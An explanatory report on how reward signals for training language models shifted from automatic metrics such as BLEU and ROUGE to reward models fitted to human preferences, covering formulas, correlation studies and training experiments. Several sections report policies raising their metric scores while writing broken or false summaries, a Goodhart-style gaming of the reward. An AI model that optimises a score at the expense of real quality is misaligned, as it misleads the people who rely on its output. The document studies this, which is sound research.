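# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: why reward signals moved from automatic metrics to human preferences

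## How a language model is trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a score derived from people's choices between its outputs. A language model is a program that continues a text by assigning a probability to everything that might come next. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number called the reward signal, and adjusts itself so that outputs with high rewards become more common. In the mid-2010s, researchers who applied reinforcement learning to text mostly took the reward from an automatic metric such as BLEU or ROUGE, a fixed procedure that scores a text without a person. From about 2019, they increasingly took it from a second model trained on human preferences. OpenAI used this method for its InstructGPT models in 2022, and it became the standard method.

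### Learning by imitation

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model reads a human-written text up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the token the writer really used becomes more probable. For a text with tokens $w_1$ to $w_T$, the quantity to minimize, in the form that Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, give it, is

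$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each term is near zero when the model gave the writer's token a probability near one, and grows as that probability falls.

Developers first apply this loss to an enormous body of general text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model writes fluently but is not much use as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produces the right name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009, because nothing in pretraining marks where a helpful answer would stop.

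Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. People write example answers, and the developers train the model to imitate them, using the same loss as before. This helps a great deal, but the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) begins its case for human preferences with this weakness.

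The loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gives to the writer's own word, not on which other words it favours. Suppose the human-written summary of a news story reads "the company cut 200 jobs", and the model has got as far as "the company". One version of the model gives "cut" a probability of 0.3 and most of the remainder to "shed". Another gives "cut" 0.3 and most of the remainder to "added". Both have a loss of $-\log 0.3$, about 1.2, on this token, even though "shed" would keep the summary true and "added" would make it false. Over a large training set, the second version would have a higher loss, since "shed" will be the writer's word in some other story about layoffs and "added" almost never will. But that correction is indirect, and its strength depends on how often each word turns up rather than on how much harm the mistake does. Stiennon and colleagues add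 that the same loss pushes a model to imitate all of its examples, including the poor ones.

In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues described another problem, which they named exposure bias. In training, the model always continues a prefix that a person wrote. In use, it continues its own words, so an early mistake gives it a prefix unlike those it was trained on, which leads to more mistakes. They addressed this by having the model write whole sentences during training and grading those sentences.

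### Learning from a score

The terms of reinforcement learning carry over to text fairly directly. The language model is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. Choosing a token is an action. When the output is complete, the training algorithm receives the reward, one number for the whole text. The aim is to maximize the expected reward, the average over the outputs the policy would produce.

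The method for doing so is the policy gradient, and its simplest form is an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, write it as a loss to minimize. Turned round into a quantity to increase, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

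Here $x$ is the prompt, such as an article to summarize, and $y$ is an output. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to $y$ in response to $x$. The reward for that output is $r(x,y)$, and $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over outputs $y$ drawn from the policy.

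The algorithm can't average over every possible text, so it uses a sample. It generates an output, obtains the reward for it, computes which change to the parameters would make that output more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward.

The formula also settles a problem that had kept metrics out of training. Ordinary training needs a loss with a slope: nudge a parameter, and the loss must move a little. BLEU and ROUGE have no useful slope. They count matching words, and a tiny change in the parameters either leaves the chosen words as they were or swaps one of them outright, so the score stays flat and then jumps. REINFORCE gets round this because the expected reward is a sum over outputs, each one's probability multiplied by its reward:

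$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect the probability that the model produces a given text, but not the text's score. Because this probability changes smoothly with $\theta$, the expected reward has the gradient $\sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Substituting $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ for $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ gives the REINFORCE formula. The reward is only a multiplier in this formula, so the algorithm works the same way whether the reward comes from a word count, a person's verdict or another neural network.

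Two practical difficulties shaped later work, and the first is noise. If all rewards are positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled output, good or bad, and the policy improves only because good outputs get a bigger push. The usual fix is to weight each sample by $r(x,y) - b$, where $b$ is a baseline, so that outputs scoring above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, the average gradient stays the same, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one. Rennie and colleagues used as their baseline the score of the sentence the model writes when it always picks its most probable next word, so a sample got a positive weight only if it scored higher than that sentence.

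The other difficulty is the size of the search. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences, and a policy that starts at random will practically never produce one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in any reasonable time. They had to start from a model already trained by imitation, apply reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each sentence, and extend it step by step to the whole sentence. RLHF still starts with imitation before training on a reward. Their method raised the ROUGE-2 score (a version of ROUGE that counts pairs of words) on headline writing from 13.01 for the imitation-trained model to 16.22, and raised BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73.

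Their experiments also gave an early sign that training a policy to score higher on one metric can lower its score on another, even when both metrics count shared words. The headline model rewarded with ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model trained by imitation alone, while a model rewarded with BLEU reached 9.32.

### How BLEU and ROUGE are computed

Both metrics compare the model's output with a reference text, an answer that a person wrote for the same input. They count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words (for example, "200 jobs" is a 2-gram). BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on precision, the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the precision for n-grams of one to four words and penalizes outputs that are too short.

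ROUGE, a counterpart for summaries, came out in 2004. Lin's *ROUGE* bases ROUGE-N on recall, the share of n-grams in the reference that also occur in the output. Researchers often also report F1, the harmonic mean of recall $R$ and precision $P$, which is $2PR/(P+R)$. ROUGE was appealing because it saved human effort. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation for a summarization contest at the time would take more than 3,000 hours, whereas a program can count words with very little computation. This saving matters even more in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every sampled output.

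A constructed example shows what the counting can miss. The reference is "the company cut 200 jobs", and we score two candidates by ROUGE-1, which compares single words.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "the company did not cut 200 jobs" | "the firm laid off two hundred workers" |
| Agrees with the reference? | No, it says the opposite | Yes |
| Words shared with the reference | the, company, cut, 200, jobs | the |
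| Recall | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| Precision | 5/7 | 1/7 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

If these F1 scores are used as rewards, with their mean of 0.5 as the baseline, candidate A gets a weight of +0.33 and candidate B a weight of −0.33. The update therefore makes the false sentence more likely and the true one less likely. Because the whole sentence gets one reward, the word "not" receives the same credit as "jobs".

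Other versions of the metrics also fail to rank candidate B above candidate A. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps, also gives candidate A 0.83, because A contains the entire reference in order. Plain BLEU gives both candidates zero, since neither shares a run of four words with the reference. Adding references helps, but not enough here. Lin scores a candidate against each reference and keeps the best result. With "the firm laid off 200 workers" as a second reference, candidate B would rise to 0.77, still below candidate A. Lin recognized this weakness, noting that "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score when measured against "police killed the gunman".

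An example like this proves only that such errors are possible. These metrics were built to rank whole systems by scores averaged over hundreds of texts, and a metric that scores some sentences wrongly could still rank the systems correctly. Training is a harder test than ranking because the policy gradient acts on the score of each sampled output and keeps raising the probability of whatever scores well.

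### From a formula to a fitted model

The obvious alternative is to have a person read every sampled output and give it a number, which REINFORCE could use directly as the reward. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers were training simulated robots and players of Atari video games. They had a person watch two clips of one or two seconds each and pick the better one, which took three to five seconds. They fitted a function to these choices to predict how good any piece of behaviour is, and trained the policy on the predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of a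 person's time.

RLHF for language models works in the same way. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries there are three steps:

1. Labelers, people paid to judge outputs, read a post and two summaries of it, and say which summary is better. Each such judgement is a preference comparison.
2. The developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it so that the summary the labeler preferred tends to get the higher number. This is the reward model.
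3. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm called PPO, which keeps each update small, makes the high scorers likelier. A deduction from the reward, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from.

In the third step, the reward model scores the policy's outputs, and people rarely grade them directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used two million sampled outputs in each training run. For continuing a story in a given style, labelers made about 5,000 choices, or one for every 400 outputs the reward model scored. For summarization they made 60,000, or one for every 33. In some runs labelers kept making choices while the policy trained, but those choices were used to refit the reward model, which still supplied the policy's reward.

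This report examines a change in where the scoring rule comes from. With BLEU or ROUGE, a researcher writes the rule in advance. With RLHF, developers fit the rule to a sample of human choices, then use it to score text without human involvement, as they would use ROUGE. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and metrics do much the same job, because each takes in a text and returns a score that should agree with human judgement. Gehrmann also points to cases in between, such as BLEURT, a learned metric from 2020 that researchers built for evaluation and later tried as a reward.

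Despite this overlap, ROUGE and reward models differ in two ways that matter for training. ROUGE needs a reference text for every input, while a reward model needs only the prompt and the output, so it can score a reply to a request that no one has ever answered by hand. ROUGE is also easier to explain, since anyone can work out on paper why candidate A scored higher under it. A reward model might well rank candidate B first if its labelers had read the story and chosen accordingly, but that ranking would be hard to trace because it depends on millions or billions of parameters. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff, in which reward models apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque.

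### Timeline, 2015 to 2022

- **2015:** Ranzato and colleagues, at Facebook, train models for headlines, translation and image captions with BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards.
- **2016:** Rennie and colleagues, at IBM, reward captions with CIDEr, another metric that compares an output with references, and lift the best CIDEr result on a standard captioning test from 104.9 to 114.7.
- **2017:** Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, use ROUGE as a reward for summaries of news articles. They warn that a system can raise its ROUGE score without becoming more readable, and mix the imitation loss back in as a safeguard. In the same year Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, fit a reward to human comparisons for games and simulated robots.
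- **2019:** Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, bring that method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.
- **2020:** Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, apply it to summaries of Reddit posts with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and release a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.
- **2022:** OpenAI's InstructGPT extends the method from single tasks to instructions of every kind.

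According to Lambert, RLHF is now "just one piece of post-training", the work that follows pretraining. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside verifiable rewards and rubric rewards. Verifiable rewards come from checks with a definite answer, while rubric rewards come from an AI judge that scores an output against written criteria.

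## Correlation studies: do automatic metrics agree with human judges?

Most studies of whether a metric is trustworthy don't involve training a model. Researchers have people rate a fixed set of outputs, compute the metric's score for the same outputs, and check how closely the scores agree with the ratings. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) compares using a metric to judging an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of by the length and quality of their lives, as medical trials may do. Such a substitute is sound only if earlier studies have shown that it predicts the outcome.

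Many of these studies report Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). For $n$ outputs without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of output $i$. Suppose people rank five summaries of an article from first to fifth, and a metric puts those same summaries in places 4, 2, 1, 3 and 5. The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho$ is 0.3. The readers' favourite has landed in fourth place and their third choice is on top.

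### Ranking systems and ranking outputs

Researchers can measure agreement at two levels. At the system level, they average each system's scores over many inputs and check whether the metric ranks the systems in the same order as people do. At the output level, they check whether the metric ranks several outputs for a single input as people do.

A metric's scores can correlate well with quality across systems but poorly across single texts, because averaging removes much of the error. Suppose a text's score is its true quality plus an error, and the errors have three times the spread of quality. The correlation across single texts is then $1/\sqrt{1+3^2}$, or about 0.32. If the errors are independent, averaging each system's scores over 500 texts shrinks the spread of the errors by a factor of $\sqrt{500}$, about 22. If the systems' true average quality has half the spread of single-text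 quality, the correlation across systems is about 0.97.

Reinforcement learning depends on how well a metric agrees with human judges on individual outputs, because each update uses the scores of individual outputs. Some scoring errors cancel out over thousands of prompts and only slow learning. But a metric makes the same error every time it scores the same text, and many errors share a cause, such as giving higher scores to text just for being longer. A policy can learn to produce whatever text these errors reward.

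Reiter's review covers 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments, taken from 34 papers. It sorts them by thresholds from medical research, with 0.85 or more as high and anything below 0.70 as low. The correlations were mostly medium or high only when BLEU was used to rank whole machine translation systems. They were poor for single translations and for computer-written text other than translations.

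Even when ranking translation systems, BLEU agreed erratically with human judges. WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, runs a contest in which people rank competing systems. For English-to-German news, BLEU's correlation with those rankings was −0.43 in 2009, 0.22 in 2012 and 0.83 in 2013. Reiter concludes that a good correlation in one setting does not reliably predict a good one in another. The human evaluations also had a weakness, since nearly all of them recorded opinions about texts. Only one paper compared BLEU scores for whole systems with how well people performed a task using the output, and all of those correlations were low or negative.

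### 2,500 rated summaries

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is the study closest to the question of rewards. It used an existing set of ratings for summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had four machine-written summaries and one written by a person, and five crowd workers had rated every summary from −1 to 1. The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article. They then tested twelve reference-based metrics and a reward model fitted to the ratings.

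| Scoring method | Spearman correlation with ratings | Share of its "good" picks that were good | Share of good summaries it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 41% | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 39% | 43% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.311 | 41% | 45% |
| METEOR (word matching that allows for synonyms) | 0.305 | 41% | 44% |
| BERT similarity to the reference | 0.312 | 44% | 48% |
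| InferSent similarity to the reference | 0.329 | 42% | 46% |
| Learned reward | 0.505 | 56% | 61% |

BERT and InferSent are neural networks that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that a program can compare meanings instead of words. All twelve metrics fell between 0.256 and 0.329, and only 39% to 44% of the summaries each one picked as good were good. Ties aside, at most two summaries in five can be good under this definition, so random picks could be right up to 40% of the time. The metrics may be little better than chance, depending on how many articles had two good summaries.

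The study also reports Pearson's correlation with human ratings, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. It was 0.304 for ROUGE-1 and 0.531 for the learned reward. If a summary scores one standard deviation above average, the best linear guess is that people rate it 0.304 standard deviations above average when the metric is ROUGE-1, and 0.531 when it is the learned reward. The gain in quality from choosing summaries by the learned reward would thus be roughly three-quarters larger than from choosing equally selectively by ROUGE-1, at least among summaries like these.

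The large improvement came from combining human ratings with a pretrained language model. When Böhm and colleagues fitted the same kind of network to the same ratings but replaced BERT with older text representations, the correlation was only 0.318 or 0.354. BERT similarity without any ratings gave 0.312. The need for both may help explain why learned rewards for text became common only once pretrained language models were available. The comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because the researchers tested it on summaries from the same systems that produced the summaries used to fit it.

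They also caution that designing a good reward is a different goal from designing a good metric. A metric should rank texts of every quality and ideally work across genres, whereas a reward can serve a single task and mainly needs to separate the best outputs from the mediocre ones. ROUGE-2 failed to make this distinction, giving summaries with the highest possible rating about the same average score as those with lower ratings.

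### Why a metric weakens as systems improve

A metric's agreement with people also depends on whose outputs it scores. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their labelers preferred whichever of two summaries had the higher ROUGE score. The labelers did so about 57% of the time for summaries from models trained only by imitation, but about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from the human-feedback model. For these summaries, the probability that an imitation-trained model assigned to each one matched the labelers' choices 50% of the time or less, while the reward model matched them 62% of the time.

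People also disagree about summaries, so that 62% is better than it looks. On a set of news articles, two labelers made the same choice 66.9% of the time, and the larger reward model matched a labeler 66.5% of the time, although its training data came from Reddit. When the researchers swapped who did what to whom in a summary, an error that word counting misses, this model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. It was weaker on length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

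One reason for ROUGE's decline is the quality of the reference texts. Similarity to a reference is a useful sign of quality when most outputs are worse than the reference. But once a model writes better summaries than the reference writer, as labelers judged this one to do, moving closer to the reference can make its summaries worse. Evidence from translation fits this explanation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared language pairs where judges rated the human reference above every machine translation with pairs where the reference ranked in the middle. BLEU's system-level agreement with people was about 0.15 lower where the reference ranked in the middle, while several language models that scored translations without a reference did better there. The language pairs also differ in other ways, so reference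 quality may not explain the whole gap.

The other reason is statistical. As systems improve, their outputs become more similar in quality, and scoring errors that were once small relative to the real differences begin to determine the ranking. This problem affects any scoring method, including reward models and human labelers.

### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

The WMT metrics contest has the longest record of comparing automatic metrics with human judges, and its recent results show that newer methods do not always beat word counting. In 2025, language models acting as judges were best at ranking whole systems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given only a prompt asking for a score, reached 0.849 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while BLEU reached 0.770. On single passages, however, GPT-4.1 scored 0.489, below both BLEU at 0.543 and chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, at 0.554.

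Lavie and colleagues called this result surprising and could not fully explain it. They had picked longer, harder texts and more languages than in earlier years. One of their controls gives reason for caution about the passage-level numbers. This model read only the translation, so it could not check accuracy against the original or a reference, yet it still scored 0.494.

In the 2026 contest, by contrast, the judge models led on both single passages and whole systems, according to results for eight translation directions reprinted in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026). On single passages, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 without seeing a reference, while chrF scored 0.601. The organizers had changed the passage-level measure, so only the order of the methods can be compared with 2025, not the scores. ChrF still ranked whole systems nearly as well as Gemini did, at 0.890 against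 0.924, so a developer who only wants to know which of two translation systems is better loses little by using it. But a reward has to grade single outputs, so the larger passage-level gap is the relevant one.

Results also depend on the kind of text. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a review of literary translation in which word-overlap metrics broadly matched experts or readers in only one of seven studies. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested translation metrics on chemistry, a field new to the metrics, and found agreement of 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 between human annotators.

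Chemistry may be unusual in having such consistent annotators. Tencent's team had ten professionals score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks a language model agrees with a person as well as another person does, partly because people often agree so little. A low correlation can come from inconsistent raters as well as from a bad metric, so a fair test compares how well the metric and a second person each agree with the first.

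### Are reward models metrics?

Gehrmann, who regards reward models as closely related to metrics, argues that reward model developers have ignored what metric researchers already knew. Fewer than 10% of the citations counted from 2021 to 2025 crossed between the two fields. Two small experiments suggest that this neglect has done some harm.

In one study, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on the hard part of a test for reward models. The task is to pick which of two translations people had rated higher. CometKiwi has 550 million parameters, far fewer than the two models that had done best on the test.

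| Correct choices (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi won clearly on translation into Chinese, came within a point of the best on translation into German, and lost on translation into English. The other experiment tested whether a summary's claims are attributable to the article, using 7,793 human verdicts in several languages. A metric that other researchers had trained for this purpose reached a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts. None of the language-model judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got above 0.50. Those two models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, so a second model would have corrected few of the first one's mistakes.

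These results count against the assumption that a bigger, more general model makes a better scorer, but they offer little support for BLEU or ROUGE. CometKiwi and the attribution metric are both neural networks fitted to human judgements, and both work without a reference text, so they closely resemble reward models. The attribution metric also had the advantage of training on data from the same collection as the test. CometKiwi's success has not lasted. In the 2026 WMT figures, it ranks last of the eleven methods that *Hy-MT3* lists, scoring 0.426 for single passages, well below chrF.

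So Gehrmann's comparison is most convincing as a claim about method. A reward model needs the same checks as a metric, including agreement with human judges on individual outputs and calibration. In a calibrated model, equal gaps in score reflect equal gaps in quality. Popular tests for reward models mostly measure how often the model picks the best output and leave out calibration, although some training methods use the size of the score gap. The comparison has limits, because a metric usually measures one defined quality, such as translation accuracy, while a reward model for an assistant also has to score refusals and tone. Those scores depend on what the developer wants, which no public set of ratings can determine.

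Gehrmann also advises against using one model for both training and evaluation, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Correlation studies don't test what happens when a metric becomes a target. The 2,500 rated summaries came from existing systems, and the correlations describe how well each method sorts summaries of that kind. A policy trained on one of those methods writes texts that no rater in the study saw, and it writes more of whatever the method scores too highly.

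The WMT organizers found some evidence of this in their own contest, where some competing translation systems had probably used learned metrics in training. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, the system-level agreement of COMET, a widely used learned metric, with human judges rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed. They warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. Because a metric's agreement with people can change with the text it scores, researchers have to train a policy on the metric and then ask people whether they like what it writes.

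## Training experiments: rewarding a metric against rewarding human judgement

Ranzato and colleagues rewarded BLEU and ROUGE in 2015 to remove two mismatches between training and use. The first was exposure bias. The second was that imitation training grades a model one word at a time, while researchers tested the finished model by the BLEU or ROUGE score of whole outputs. Using that test score as the reward addresses both.

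Rewarding a metric does not fix a mismatch between that metric and what readers want, and Ranzato and colleagues measured success with the same metrics they had rewarded. One of their sample headlines shows what such scores can miss. The news story began by saying that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical extra measures. The rewarded model's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which drops the "if" and turns a warning into a report. The imitation-trained model's headline for the same story was garbled, so the reward may not have made things worse, but only a reader could judge that.

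### Higher scores without better text

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained an English-to-French model to imitate the translations in 36 million sentence pairs, then refined it by reinforcement learning. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a similar metric as the reward, the smaller of precision and recall for runs of one to four words. They also asked readers to judge the translations.

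Refinement raised the average BLEU score of a single English-to-French model from 38.95 to 39.92. On English-to-German, the score barely changed, from 24.67 to 24.60. A system combining eight English-to-French models scored 40.35 without refinement and 41.16 with it. People fluent in both languages also rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after, compared with 3.87 for an older translation system and 4.82 for human translators.

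Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. The first two are plausible. Between the older system and the unrefined neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would add only about 0.14 to the rating, which might not be detectable in a sample of this size. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against a small improvement, though it is decent evidence against a large one. The team still left reinforcement learning out when it trained models on Google's production data, because it doubted that the method improved anything except BLEU.

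A year later, Paulus and colleagues got a worse and much clearer result. They trained a model to summarize news articles by imitation, then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
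| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote the worst summaries. Their most common fault was broken sentences near the end. One summary of an article about a Formula 1 race included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article used mostly whole sentences and scored 41.58.

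One example shows where some of those points came from. The reference summary said that Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The rewarded model wrote "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." That credits the wrong driver, who had not started the race, and breaks the sentence in two. But most of its words occur in the reference in the same order, which is mostly what ROUGE-L measures. Rewarding ROUGE-2 instead produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length, with sentences that often ended abruptly.

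### Was the missing anchor to blame?

The last row of the table suggests a defence of ROUGE. For that model, Paulus and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the reinforcement learning loss and the imitation loss:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ml}}$$

Here $L_{\text{rl}}$ falls as the expected ROUGE reward rises, and $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the imitation loss. $\gamma$ was set to 0.9984, largely because the two losses differ in size. The imitation loss keeps the model close to human-written text. With it included, readability rose to 7.04, slightly above the imitation-only model's score, and relevance rose too.

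RLHF also has an anchor, the KL penalty, so it would be unfair to compare a learned reward that has an anchor with a ROUGE reward that doesn't. The drop to 4.18 should not count as the normal result of rewarding ROUGE. The mixed model's scores are evidence that a metric reward can even help, by about 0.3 points out of 10 on both scales.

This defence has limits. The Google team had also mixed the imitation loss into its training, and its raters saw no improvement. The anchor also restrains the policy, so the mixed model lost 1.29 of the 2.86 ROUGE-1 points that the reward alone had gained. Within the range that the anchor allows, the reward still determines which outputs become more common. On the Formula 1 story, the anchor fixed the grammar but not the facts. The mixed model falsely wrote that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", yet its summary had a higher ROUGE-1 score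 (44.00) than the imitation-trained model's, which contained a different invented claim, about Azerbaijan.

### Did the reward matter at all?

Alternatively, the model may have learned little from the reward during reinforcement learning, in which case the choice between BLEU and human judgement would hardly matter. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this with a German-to-English model in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Training with a reward based on BLEU raised the model's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

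A constant reward contains no information about quality, and on average it should not change the model. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from an internal score for each word. Under a constant reward of 1, the update changes the first word's score in proportion to +0.1 when training samples that word and −0.9 when it samples the other. The average change is proportional to $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$.

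But most contexts come up only a few times in training. If this one comes up three times, the chance of sampling only the most likely word is $0.9^3$, or about 73%, and each time that word is sampled it becomes even more likely. The model therefore concentrates more probability on words that were already likely, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. In their translation model, entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training on the BLEU reward. Earlier research had linked more concentrated distributions to higher BLEU scores, so this concentration alone could explain the gain, with no contribution from the reward.

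They also argued that the method can rarely correct a real mistake, because it can reinforce only what it samples and it seldom samples a word the model considers unlikely. In their simulations, the correct word became the model's top choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In the real model, when the top choice was wrong, the correct word was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

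Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, ran similar experiments but got different results. They took a model trained on one collection of German and English texts and adapted it to subtitles of talks. Using BLEU as the reward raised the model's BLEU score from 20.35 to 22.62. Adding a running average of past rewards as a baseline raised it to 24.53, and a related method that compares five samples at a time reached 27.08. With a constant reward, BLEU got worse at the normal learning rate and improved by only 0.09 on average at a lower one.

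The two results can be reconciled. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also saw only small gains when they trained on the kind of text their model already knew, at most about half a point with their standard search setting. They suggest that Choshen and colleagues saw no benefit from an informative reward because the model Choshen and colleagues used had little left to learn from that data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that rescaling the reward improved BLEU without making the distribution more peaked, which counts against peakiness as the whole explanation.

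So the content of the reward can matter, especially where the model starts out weak. But Choshen and colleagues' warning still holds that a small rise in BLEU after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Both studies measured quality by BLEU alone, so their results don't show whether readers would have liked the translations better.

### Changing only the reward

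Böhm and colleagues kept the training method but replaced the metric with a reward learned from people. They had fitted this reward to 2,500 rated summaries, and it agreed with human ratings much better than ROUGE did.

The experiment used an existing summarizer with two parts, one that picks sentences from the article and another that rewrites them. Reinforcement learning trains only the part that picks. In the original system, the reward for each chosen sentence is its ROUGE-L score against a sentence of the reference summary, and the reward for the finished summary is its ROUGE-1 score. In the new version, the reward for each sentence is the amount it adds to the learned score of the summary so far, and the reward for the finished summary is its learned score.

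| Reward for the sentence picker | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating (1 to 3) | Articles where it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

ROUGE and the human ratings moved in opposite directions. Repetition explains some of the difference. Six summaries contained redundant sentences under the ROUGE reward, compared with two under the learned reward.

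The test was small, with three people rating summaries of 20 articles. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0057), but three people's ratings are limited evidence of what readers in general prefer. Böhm and colleagues also made the new version stop adding sentences once a summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference, roughly the length of the original system's summaries. This keeps length from explaining the result, but it means that the reward was not quite the only difference between the two systems.

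In a second test, three systems that only extract sentences summarised 30 articles, and five people rated the summaries. The system trained on the learned reward got the highest average rating, 2.52, and the two trained on ROUGE got 2.27 and 1.66. The three systems' ROUGE-1 scores were in the reverse order, at 39.6, 40.0 and 41.5 respectively. The systems differed in design as well as reward, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much the learned reward helped. It is better evidence that a higher ROUGE score can go with a worse summary, even among competent systems.

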